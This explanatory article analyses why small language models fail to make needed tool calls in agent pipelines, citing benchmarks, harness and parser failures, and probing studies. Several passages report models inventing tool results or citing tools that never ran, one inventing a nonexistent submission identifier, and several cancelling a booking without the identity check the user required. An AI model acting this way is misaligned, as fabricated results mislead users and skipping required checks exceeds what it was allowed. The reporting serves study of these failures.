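# Why small language models fail to call tools in agent pipelines, and which design changes help

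## How does a language model call a tool, and where can the call be lost?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. One of those tokens is then added to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. On its own, the model produces only text, so it cannot look up this morning's weather report, check a company's order records or send an email. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists a project named TALM among the early attempts to overcome these limits. TALM trained smaller models to write calls to outside software and use the results.

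A tool is a function that software outside the model can run, such as a weather lookup or a database query. A tool call is the model's request to run a named tool with stated arguments. The harness is the software that gives the model a list of tools, reads its calls, runs them and returns the results. An agent is a model and a harness that go back and forth until a task is done, and an agent pipeline is a larger program that uses agents for some of its steps.

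Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, the model writes a structured request, and the developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) carries it out. The request is only text until the harness recognises it, so an agent can fail to use a tool either because the model wrote no request or because the harness didn't recognise the one it wrote.

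### Which models are small

There is no agreed size below which a model is small, but here the word means up to roughly 10 billion parameters. vLLM is a popular program that runs open models. The list of supported models in *Tool Calling*, part of its manual, includes both FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, and a version of GigaChat3 with 702 billion.

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, which makes their size ambiguous. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. The active number, meaning the parameters used to compute any one token, largely determines its speed and running cost. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion active, as its name indicates. It uses about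 as much computation per token as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model but has far more parameters in which to store what it learned, so its results are poor evidence about ordinary models of that size. It is not small by its total count, whereas GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B is small by both counts.

### The loop of request, call, result and answer

OpenAI divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model a request and the tools it may use; the model returns a call; the application runs the code; the application sends a second request with the tool's output; and the model returns a final answer or more calls. Anthropic describes the same process as a loop controlled by the stop reason in each reply. As long as the stop reason is "tool_use", the application runs the tools and sends back the results. Any other stop reason ends the loop.

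Under that exit test, the harness treats a model that has finished its work the same as one that has skipped a call it needed, because both send a reply with no call in it. For example, when a reply contains no parsed call, sample code for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, prints "No weather tool call needed", followed by the model's text.

The developer can also set how much choice the model has about calling a tool. OpenAI, vLLM and Anthropic offer the same four basic settings under slightly different names. When a request includes tools, OpenAI and Anthropic make calling them optional by default.

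| Calls are | OpenAI and vLLM | Anthropic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | auto | auto | The model may call tools or answer in text |
| Required | required | any | The model must call at least one tool |
| Forced to one tool | a named function | tool | The model must call that tool |
| Forbidden | none | none | The model can only answer in text |

Under "required" or a named function, vLLM uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format at each step. This makes the call fit the tool's schema, the formal description of its fields and types. Under "auto", the model generates freely and vLLM searches the raw text for calls afterwards, unless the developer has marked at least one tool as strict. When a call is forced, vLLM guarantees one that parses, "not a high-quality one". A harness also can't leave "required" on throughout a task, because a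 model that must call a tool on every turn can never give its answer.

### One request, followed through every step

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks an agent what the weather will be in Tokyo tomorrow. The harness has one suitable tool and describes it in JSON, a common text notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Gets the forecast for a city on a given date.",
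  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City name"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The model never sees the code behind the function, so these lines are its only information about the tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used library for open models, lists the parts that matter as the function's name, the names and types of its arguments, and the written description. A poor description can lose the call before the model generates any tokens. For example, Google warns that software that writes the schema automatically may reduce an argument with several inner fields to a bare "object", which leaves the model no way to tell which fields to fill in.

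Next the harness uses a chat template to turn the question and the tool description into a single text that the model will continue. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* explains that templates differ between model families because developers trained the families on different control markers. The Qwen3 template, described in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, lists the schemas as JSON between a pair of tags in the opening system message and instructs the model to return a JSON object. Gemma 4's template rewrites the same schema in a more compact notation, with special markers in place of quotation marks. In both cases the tool description is part of the prompt, and OpenAI counts it against the limit on how much text the model can take in. If the harness applies the wrong template, or one with no place for tools, the model may not receive a usable description of `get_forecast`. The prompt also has to contain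 today's date, or the model cannot work out which day "tomorrow" is. An example from Qwen about tomorrow's temperature in San Francisco states the current date in the question.

Now the model generates its reply. A good reply is a call in the model's native call format, the markup for tool calls that it learned in training. From Gemma 4 the text would be an opening marker, then `call:get_forecast{city:Tokyo,date:2026-12-06}` with a special quotation marker on either side of each value, then a closing marker. Qwen3 would put this between two tags:

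`{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Tokyo", "date": "2026-12-06"}}`

Some other models write a line of Python, `[get_forecast(city='Tokyo', date='2026-12-06')]`. All of these formats express the same request. If the model writes no request, the outcome is **no call**. It might answer from memory that Tokyo is usually cool and dry in early December, which can look acceptable to the user, or it might announce that it will check the forecast and then stop.

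The raw text then goes to a parser, the code that finds a call and turns it into data. Google's demonstration parser for Gemma 4 searches for one pattern: the opening marker, the word "call", a function name, arguments in braces, and the closing marker. If the harness's limit on reply length cuts the text off just before the closing marker, the parser returns an empty list, and the code that should have run the tool does nothing and raises no error. The same happens if Gemma writes its call in Qwen's format. Both are examples of an **unreadable call**, in which the model writes the right tool name and arguments but the parser doesn't recognize the call.

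Since formats differ, vLLM has separate parsers for different model families, and the operator must choose one when starting the server. The chosen parser can still miss a call if the model strays from its own format. vLLM warns that Llama's smaller models "frequently fail to emit tool calls in the correct format", and it flags the Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in its list. Large models lose calls this way too. In July 2025 a user of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, posted an example in a forum thread titled *DeepSeek-V3 tool_choice="auto", not working but tool_choice="required" is working*. The reply's text contained the argument "San Francisco, CA" and a marker for the end of a call, yet the parsed list of calls was empty and the stop reason indicated a normal finish. A parser can also corrupt a call that it finds. Google's demonstration code converts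 any value that looks like a number into a number, so a postal code of 02139 would reach the function as 2139.

A call that parses may still be a **wrong call**. If the model puts 2026-12-05 in the date field, a day too early, the tool runs normally and returns an accurate forecast for the wrong day. Google advises developers to validate function names and arguments before running anything. Validation would catch a call to a function that does not exist or a date in the wrong format, but not a well-formed date that is wrong. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), a paper on role-playing agents, reports that in its best configuration, function names scored 71.4% with credit for partial matches. Under exact matching, function names scored 30.8% and arguments 23.1%.

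If all has gone well, the harness runs `get_forecast` for Tokyo on 6 December and receives a result such as `{"temperature": 9, "weather": "rain"}`. But tools themselves fail fairly often. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors.

The harness adds the call and its result to the conversation, and the chat template turns both into text for the model's next turn. Small incompatibilities can break this step. One of Mistral's chat templates raises an error unless every call has an identifier of exactly nine digits. vLLM generates longer identifiers, so it supplies an altered template. OpenAI's interface represents a call as a JSON string, but Hugging Face's library expects a structured object. Hugging Face says this difference may cause errors or "strange model behavior".

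Finally, the model continues the longer text and should tell the user to expect rain and 9 degrees. If it forecasts sunshine or replies that it has no access to weather data, the failure is an **ignored result**. In a discussion titled *Tool Calling and Tags and Context awareness*, a user of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reports that the model responded as if it had not called a search tool, even though the results had arrived. This one report doesn't establish whether the model failed to use the results or the user's custom harness presented them badly. Models also make the opposite mistake of accepting a bad result. According to Dong and colleagues, a model that reviews its own work rarely contradicts a tool result that is well formed but wrong.

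### Counting lost calls

Each of these failures needs a different repair, but the usual statistics do not keep them apart. The most direct measure is the skip rate. It covers only required tasks, meaning tasks that need a tool:

skip rate = required tasks with no executed call ÷ all required tasks

The invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the harness executed at least one call. For tasks that require a call, it equals one minus the skip rate. For a mixed set of tasks, it also counts tasks in which the call was unnecessary. A bad agent that looks up the weather in response to every message therefore has an invocation rate of 100% and a skip rate of zero.

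An invented set of 100 required tasks shows what the skip rate picks up:

| Outcome | What the logs show | Skipped call? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | Raw text with no attempt at a call | Yes | 20 |
| Unreadable call | An attempted call in the raw text, but no parsed call | Yes | 10 |
| Wrong call | A parsed call with the wrong tool or arguments | Only if the harness refuses to run it | 15 |
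| Ignored result | A correct call and its result, then an answer that does not use it | No | 5 |
| Success | A correct call and an answer based on its result | No | 50 |

If the harness ran all 15 wrong calls, the skip rate is 30% and the invocation rate is 70%, although only half the tasks succeeded. A parser that recovered the ten unreadable calls would cut the skip rate to 20% with no change to the model. A researcher who counted attempted calls in the raw text, instead of executed ones, would report an invocation rate of 80% from the same logs. Readers therefore can't compare two published rates without knowing what each study counted as a call, and they need the raw text to distinguish a missing call from an unreadable one.

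### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

The best-known test of tool calling has a narrower aim, which is to check whether the call itself was right. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, wanted a method that would scale to thousands of functions, so most of their scoring compares the structure of calls without running the tools. The scorer converts the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, the structure a programming language builds when it reads code, with the function at the top and its arguments below. It then compares this tree with the expected call. The conversion removes differences in spacing but keeps any in the function or its arguments.

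An example in the leaderboard's style, from NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, is a question about the weather in San Francisco and New York, which the model should handle with two calls to `get_weather`, one for each city. *UniACE* (2026), a framework that rescores the leaderboard's tasks with a language model as judge, requires the function names to match strictly and the number of calls to match exactly in such cases, but allows the calls in any order. Other categories offer several functions of which only one fits. The leaderboard also tests whether a model can decide when to call a function at all. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), "relevance detection" requires some relevant call without necessarily checking its parameters, and "irrelevance detection" rewards a model for making no call when no function applies.

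Researchers who reuse these tasks often write their own scorers, which differ in how strict they are. The one in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) accepts Python-style calls, JSON and two kinds of answer marking, then requires an exact match. A model could score well there and still lose most of its calls in a harness whose parser reads only one format. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025), whose output format resembles the leaderboard's, separates the stages more usefully, checking first whether the output parses, then whether the functions and parameter names are right, and last whether everything matches. However, it repairs broken JSON before the later checks, which a live harness may not do.

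Completing a task can also take more than one correct call. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) represents a task's solution as a pair (C, E), where C is the set of required calls and E is the set of links through which one call's output becomes another's input. In the leaderboard tasks it uses, the calls are independent, so E is empty. A question about tomorrow's weather in the city where the user's sister lives has a link in E, because the model needs the result of an address lookup before it can write the forecast call. Comparing call structures also doesn't check how the model uses the result, so a model that requests the Tokyo forecast correctly and then misreports it would get full marks.

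The Berkeley group has since added tests of multi-turn conversation, web search and memory, and models score lower on them. GLM-4.6, a model of about 355 billion parameters, ranked fourth overall in the April 2026 figures recorded by the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference. It scored 87.56% on the structure of calls in the expert-written set, 68.00% on multi-turn tasks and 55.70% on memory. The tasks differ in kind as well as length, so the drop does not measure how often a correct call fails to complete the task, but the first score would have been a poor predictor of the other two.

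## How often do small and large models skip a call they need?

In *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a test of 19 language models published in July 2026, the average model skipped about 19% of the calls it needed. The three models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 25%, and the other 16, which are larger or of undisclosed size, averaged 18%. The two groups overlap, and one 8-billion-parameter model skipped slightly fewer calls than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The benchmark measures skipped calls separately from other kinds of failure.

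### How the benchmark detects a skipped call

ToolFailBench has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 control tasks that do not, both divided equally among five professional fields: finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In finance, a task that requires a tool might be to find a company's current price-to-earnings ratio, and a control task might be to explain how dollar-cost averaging works. The system prompt describes nine tools for the field and instructs the model to call one for any specific value and to answer conceptual questions directly. A model that skips a required call is therefore also disobeying an instruction.

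The tools are simulated and return invented values that contradict what a model may remember from training. In an example from Soni, a tool returns a share price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. If the model's final answer is $180, it did not use the result. The invented values can't directly affect the skip rate, because the model chooses whether to call a tool before it sees any result.

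The model can choose whether to call a tool in its first reply. If it does, it must then write its final answer without further calls. A program that applies fixed rules and two large language models each label the record. The majority label is used, except in the 1.5% of cases where all three disagree, which get the program's label. A task that requires a call can receive one of four labels: skipped call, ignored result, clean use (the model called the expected tool and based its answer on the result) or fabricated output (it called the tool but added invented data to the result).

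Under their instructions, judges also use the skipped-call label for refusals, calls that appear only as text in the answer, and calls to the wrong tool. The skip rate therefore includes some attempted calls as well as missing ones.

### Skip rates by size and family

The table shows the model families that appear in Soni's main ranking in more than one known size. It also includes Grok-4.3, which had the best overall result, for comparison. All values are percentages. "Clean use after a call" is the clean-use rate divided by (100 minus the skip rate), which removes the effect of skipped calls. "Unnecessary calls" is the share of control tasks in which the model called a tool.

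| Family | Model | Skip rate | Clean use | Clean use after a call | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 20.6 | 47.3 | 59.6 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 24.2 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 28.5 | 65.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 12.1 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 18.6 | 79.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 26.5 | 70.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 21.6 | 77.4 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
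| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 19.9 | 79.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35B-A3B | 19.0 | 78.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 27B-A4B | 24.1 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 19.1 | 78.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok | 4.3 | 11.8 | 86.3 | 97.9 | 0.8 |

Model size has some effect on how often models skip a call they need. The two small Qwen models have the highest skip rates of all 19 models, but the rate does not always fall as size increases. In the Qwen2.5 family, it falls by more than half between 7 and 32 billion parameters, then rises at 72 billion by more than chance would easily explain with 750 tasks per model. The 32-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, skips about as rarely as Grok-4.3. In the Llama family, the larger model has the higher rate, though the 3.6-point gap could be due to chance.

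The main table also leaves out the small models with the worst results. Soni ran 22 models, six of which had at most 10 billion parameters, and left three of those six out of the ranking. One of the three, a small DeepSeek model, produced garbled text because of a mismatch in its chat template or in the step that turns tokens back into text. The other two, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no valid calls on the required tasks. Counting those two as skipping every call would raise the average skip rate for small models from 25% to 55%.

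Two of the three small models in the table date from 2024, so their rates may not carry over to small models released in late 2026. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B, still skipped 26.5% of the calls it needed, only two percentage points less than Qwen2.5-7B.

### The same model can have very different rates

ToolFailBench gives every model the same prompt within a field, so its results do not show how much a skip rate depends on that prompt. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this by asking the same multiple-choice questions in five wordings. The models could call a tool to compute the answer by writing a line of text, but none of the wordings mentioned tools. One question asked for the number of heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the counting tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth,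 it counted the atoms in prose instead and got the answer wrong.

In the Qwen3 family, how often the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters called a tool depended on the wording of the request, while those with 14 billion or more called one under almost every wording. But the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, varied most. It made a call in at most 3% of attempts when the request asked for only the letter of the answer, and in at least 61% under each of the other wordings. On questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B ranged from calling in nearly every attempt to fewer than a third, depending on the wording, and most of this variation disappeared when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the instruction about answer format. When they replaced the text-based method with the models' native call format, all three models they tested called a tool every time on the molecule questions.

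Serving software can also make a model appear to skip calls. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026), the software rejected every tool request for Gemma-3-4B sent through its native interface. When the model received the tool descriptions as ordinary text, all of its calls were valid. A harness that recorded only executed calls would report a 100% skip rate for the model in the first case.

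In the same experiments, the apparent effect of model size depends on how the results are averaged. With tools described in text, the share of valid calls, averaged over separate runs, was 34% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 74% at 1.5 billion and 91% at 7 billion. Pooling the turns from all runs gives 85%, 95% and 89%, with no clear trend by size.

### What happens after the call

A model can call a tool and still fail to use the result. Llama-3.1-8B used the result cleanly in only about 60% of the required tasks in which it made a call, compared with 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and 98% for Grok-4.3. In almost all of the remaining tasks in which it made a call, Llama ignored the result. These cases made up 30% of all its required tasks.

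The two small models therefore need different repairs. If a design change eliminated skipped calls, and each model handled the extra results as well as it handles its present ones, Qwen2.5-7B would go from 65% clean use to 91%, but Llama-3.1-8B would go only from 47% to 60%. Even the 60% may be optimistic, since the tasks a model skips could also be the ones it finds hardest.

The invented values matter more for the rate of ignored results than for the skip rate. They were chosen to conflict with plausible remembered values, whereas real tools will often return something close to what the model expects. Ignoring the result would then do less harm but be harder to detect. The rate also varied by subject. Among the 17 models other than the Llamas, the median share of results ignored under the fixed rules was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that familiar figures such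 as share prices interfere with the model's use of the tool's values, but does not test this.

### Calling a tool for everything

The Llama models have moderate skip rates partly because they call tools almost regardless of the question. On the control tasks, where the correct response is a direct answer without a call, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool 98% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 78%. No other model in the main table exceeded 1.6%. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on these tasks and Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.9%, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama, scored 98%.

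The skip rate alone does not show this behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B has a skip rate of 24%, so it made the expected call on about 76% of the tasks that needed a tool, but it also called some tool on 78% of the tasks that did not. It showed little sign of distinguishing the two kinds of task. The 8-billion-parameter model called a tool for nearly every question that needed none, yet it was recorded as skipping a fifth of the calls it did need. Many of these recorded skips could be calls to the wrong tool, which both judges count as skips, but the published rates do not separate them.

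A later Llama model behaves similarly. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions for *When Tools Get in the Way*. Only the first question in each pair needs the available tool. For example, one pair asks for the current weather in Paris and then which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on every question that needed it and on 76% of those that didn't. GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, called it on 94% and 2%, respectively.

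A model can avoid an unnecessary call and still fail to answer the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool on only 8% of the questions that did not need it, but its accuracy on these questions fell from 99% with no tool to 23% with the tool available. In one case, it correctly named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues count such replies as failures, but they would pass a test that checked only for unnecessary calls.

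Unnecessary calls are also a problem in some very small models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-language model with 2.5 billion parameters. During a preview, an earlier version called a tool in response to 176 of 209 opening messages, most of which needed none. For example, it searched Wikipedia for "hi". In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) tested two Spanish-language security models, with about 0.7 and 1.1 billion parameters, on prompts that mentioned a software vulnerability or a shell command but required no call. The smaller model answered without a call on 9% of these prompts, and the larger did so on 17% after extra training.

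### Answers that cite a tool that never ran

Although glm-4-9b and mistral-7b executed no calls in ToolFailBench, several of their answers still began with "Per", followed by the name of a tool and a plausible value. The wording matches an example in the system prompt, which attributes a price-to-earnings ratio to `get_quote` and gives a date. These models appear to have copied the format of a sourced answer without looking anything up. The evidence is clearer for glm-4-9b than for mistral-7b, because the harness's parser may have missed genuine calls from mistral-7b.

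A guessed figure that cites a tool and a date is more dangerous than one with no source, because it looks as if it has already been checked, which gives a careful reader less reason to check it. In a pipeline, a later step may store the figure as retrieved data or act on it. The text of the answer doesn't show whether the model called the tool, so the harness has to compare every cited tool with its log of executed calls.

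People do not reliably notice when an agent skips a tool call it needs. In an experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), three annotators judged agents' answers against short descriptions of the tasks, and a program checked the same answers against the tool results. The program's verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18 answers. In eight of these, the majority had accepted a plausible result that the agent described without running any tool.

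Crude automatic scoring leads to the same mistake on a larger scale. On one set of 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash, which rarely executed a tool, scored 63.4% when Gurram looked for words from the reference text but 5.6% when the program checked the calls and values. Santillana found a similar error in a keyword test that gave credit whenever a tool's name appeared in the text. The two Spanish-language models scored 0.660 and 0.650 on that test. Under a stricter check that required well-formed calls, the smaller model passed all six examples, while the larger one, before its extra training, failed every example.

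Gurram tested 13 models and found that they invented tool results without an executed call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of the problem came from the harness, which gave priority to any line beginning "Final Answer". If a model wrote a call and then invented the result and an answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. Stopping generation as soon as the model had written a call would have prevented this.

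A more capable model can also invent results. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a verification tool, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to verify that disaster-relief supplies were available and submit a request for them. The model should have reported that the tool was missing. Instead it made no calls, invented quantities of bottled water and medical kits, and gave the user an identifier for a submission that did not exist.

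### Skipping one check in a longer task

Each ToolFailBench task is a single question that usually needs one call. In a longer task, a model can make several calls and still skip one it needs. Liu and colleagues tested this with a task in which the user asked the agent to cancel a travel booking only if a check of the traveller's identity succeeded. They set the verification tool to return a server error, so the right response was to try the check and then leave the booking alone.

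Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, never called the verification tool. It read the user's account record, treated that as proof of identity and cancelled the booking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without any verification. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 called the tool, got an error and cancelled anyway, in GPT-5.5's case after five failed attempts. Of the seven models the researchers describe, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried the check and then refused to cancel.

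The researchers chose this case because it was instructive, and each model attempted it once, so it can't show how often large models skip a check. It does show a gap in the usual skip rate, which counts a failure only when a task contains no executed call. Opus and Sonnet both executed a call when they cancelled the booking, so neither would be recorded as failing. To catch the skipped check, a harness would have to list the calls each task requires and refuse to run the cancellation until the verification had succeeded.

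## Why does a model answer when it should call a tool?

A model may answer without making a tool call it needs for at least three reasons. It may fail to detect that it can't do the task alone. It may detect this and still write an answer. Or the software may stop it from writing the call, for example by blocking the tokens of a call to enforce an output schema. A developer needs to know which reason applies, because training a model to detect its own limits won't help if the software is blocking its calls.

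Two research groups tested the first two explanations in 2026 by examining models' internal activations just before they reply. Both concluded that models often recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it. Their experiments show that information about the need is present in the model, but it is less clear that the model uses this information.

### Measuring when a model needs a tool

Whether a task needs a tool depends partly on the model, since a large model can do some arithmetic without a tool that a small one gets wrong. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark based on this idea. It has 18 environments, each with its own kind of task and its own tools. Some test calculation, others test factual knowledge, and others test whether the model can accurately follow a long procedure, such as tracing a computer program.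 Tasks have one step in 15 of the environments and three steps in the other three, where each step after the first needs the previous step's result.

Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Easy tasks include calculating 20 + 20 and giving the year of the first Moon landing. Hard tasks include multiplying numbers in the billions and answering a question about an invented treaty, so that no model can have learned the answer. The six models range from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and three of them (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) are small. Without tools, the six averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks, 54.4% on the medium ones and 15.5% on the hard ones.

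When the models had tools and no instruction about whether to use them, they made between 2,118 and 4,377 calls on the 2,250 one-step test tasks. Sun and colleagues call this overuse. That description fits Llama-3.3-70B, which made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks although it could solve about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools. It fits the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, less well. That model made 864 calls on the same tasks but solved only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so many of its calls were probably useful.

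Telling a model to limit its tool calls made it skip useful ones too. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, Qwen3-4B went from 2,118 calls to 484, and its accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points. For every 100 calls it cut, it lost about 17 correct answers on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. A developer whose small model already skips calls should therefore be wary of telling it that tools are expensive.

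### Calls that a model describes but never makes

Sun and colleagues also tried telling the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This worked acceptably for some Qwen models. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls and lost 5.8 points.

The same instruction almost stopped the Llama models from calling tools at all. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% accuracy to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. The researchers tried five versions of the instruction, including one that made tool use mandatory. Under every version, the 8B model made at most about 11 calls in 2,250 tasks, and the 70B model made none. Instead, the models wrote that they intended to call a tool without producing a valid call. The 8B model's 31.2% is below the 42.7% it scored on the whole benchmark with no tools available, which would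 be expected if it often announced a call and then gave no answer.

The cause is unknown. These models may have learned to put a tool call at the very start of a reply, so they rarely make one after opening with prose. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another of the group's experiments the same models made thousands of calls after a one-sentence opening. Some of the missing calls may also have been attempted in a format the harness could not read. A prompt that asks for reasoning before action can turn a model that calls tools too often into one that never calls them, and this effect differs more between model families than between sizes.

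*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can speed up the software that serves language models. In one extreme case, MiniMax-M2.1, a large open model, wrote 81,782 tokens over 75 steps and about eight minutes without making a single tool call. It named the editing tool to use, then wrote "I need to actually use the tools now" or something close to it 2,412 times.

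Nangia and colleagues interpret the log as a gap between understanding and execution. The harness could run tools, since another model, GLM-4.7, made 386 calls in it. But it may have presented the tools to MiniMax-M2.1 in a format that the model had not learned, and one run can't rule that out. The repetition is easier to explain. The harness kept returning the growing transcript to the model, and once a text contains hundreds of copies of a sentence, the model is very likely to produce another.

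An obvious remedy is for the harness to detect the problem and alert the model. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built ToolPulse, a program that does this for coding agents. It checks each proposed action before the harness runs it and each result before it reaches the model. If it detects one of five patterns, such as three identical actions in a row or an edit to a file that the agent has not opened, it adds a message to the model's next input. The researchers tried four kinds of message: a plain reminder of what the agent had just done, a reminder with fixed advice, a reminder packaged with the tool's output as JSON, and advice that a second language model wrote for the situation.

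Plain reminders worked best. The agent usefully changed course after 67.8% of the genuine problems they flagged, compared with 59.2% for fixed advice, 56.1% for advice from the second model and 52.6% for the JSON version. Some agents would have recovered anyway. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated an action three times across its runs without reminders and moved on immediately each time. The reminders also made little difference to the final result. Agents fixed 101 of 270 bugs without help and between 99 and 105 with it.

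This is only indirect evidence about skipped calls. ToolPulse sends a reminder after three consecutive replies without an action, a pattern close to what happened with MiniMax-M2.1, but Yang and colleagues count these cases together with repeated calls. In that combined category, a plain reminder led to a lasting correction in only 4 of 16 cases. The smallest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, so small models could respond differently.

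### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model uses the hidden states at the prompt's last token to choose the first token of its reply. If those states contain information that the task is too hard to do without a tool, that information is available when the model starts either a tool call or an answer.

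Sun and colleagues looked for such a sign with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted separately for each model. They first ran every task without tools. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the task as not needing a tool, and if it failed, as needing one. The probe then multiplies each number in the hidden states by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

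p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from all layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Without changing the model, the researchers chose the weights to fit the labels on 900 training tasks and tested the probe on the other 2,250.

The probes' AUROC scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model needs a tool for than to a randomly chosen task that it doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.89, so it ranked about 89 in 100 such pairs correctly. The probes' accuracy, the share of tasks they classified correctly, ranged from 85% to 89% across the six models.

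Using the probe to decide when the model should call a tool also worked better than relying on the model's own judgment. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when the model was asked whether it could solve the task without tools.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with four small models and a stricter test of need in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had each model attempt every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then fitted one probe to predict this need and another to predict whether the model would call a tool. Both probes worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the need was harder to detect on general-knowledge questions.

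Cheng and colleagues then compared the directions of the two sets of weights. If the model based its decision on whether it needed a tool, the two directions should be roughly the same. In the last layers, at the last token of the prompt, they were nearly at right angles, so changing one signal has little effect on the other. The researchers also traced individual questions for two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most cases where the model wrongly called or skipped a tool, the probe had correctly detected whether one was needed. They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

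It may be too strong to say that the model "knows" it needs a tool. A probe can predict that need from the model's hidden states, but the model may never use the same information. For example, if a question asks for the sum of two 12-digit numbers, the hidden states have to represent those numbers for the model to attempt the sum. Long numbers make failure likely, so a probe could predict failure well just by learning to detect them, even if the model made no judgement about its own ability.

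Some evidence suggests that the probes may rely on surface features of the question. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on general-knowledge questions, whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty. When Sun and colleagues applied their probe for Qwen3-4B to six sets of ordinary search questions without refitting it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. They also trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one comparable setting, this probe gave 82.2% accuracy, while the original gave 84.8% with slightly fewer calls. The original probe had therefore picked up something beyond difficulty, but the researchers accept that it may still rely on surface features.

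Tracing individual questions doesn't show whether the model has access to what the probe detects. If a probe is usually right and a model's decisions are often wrong, most of the wrong decisions will fall where the probe was right either way. A stronger test would be to alter the need signal inside the model and see whether its calls change. For now, the safest conclusion is that a small model's hidden states often contain enough information to decide whether to call a tool, but the model uses that information poorly.

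### Probe-and-Prefill

A harness can use this information even if the model does not. Sun and colleagues call their method Probe&Prefill, and it has three steps:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the harness copies the hidden states at the last token.
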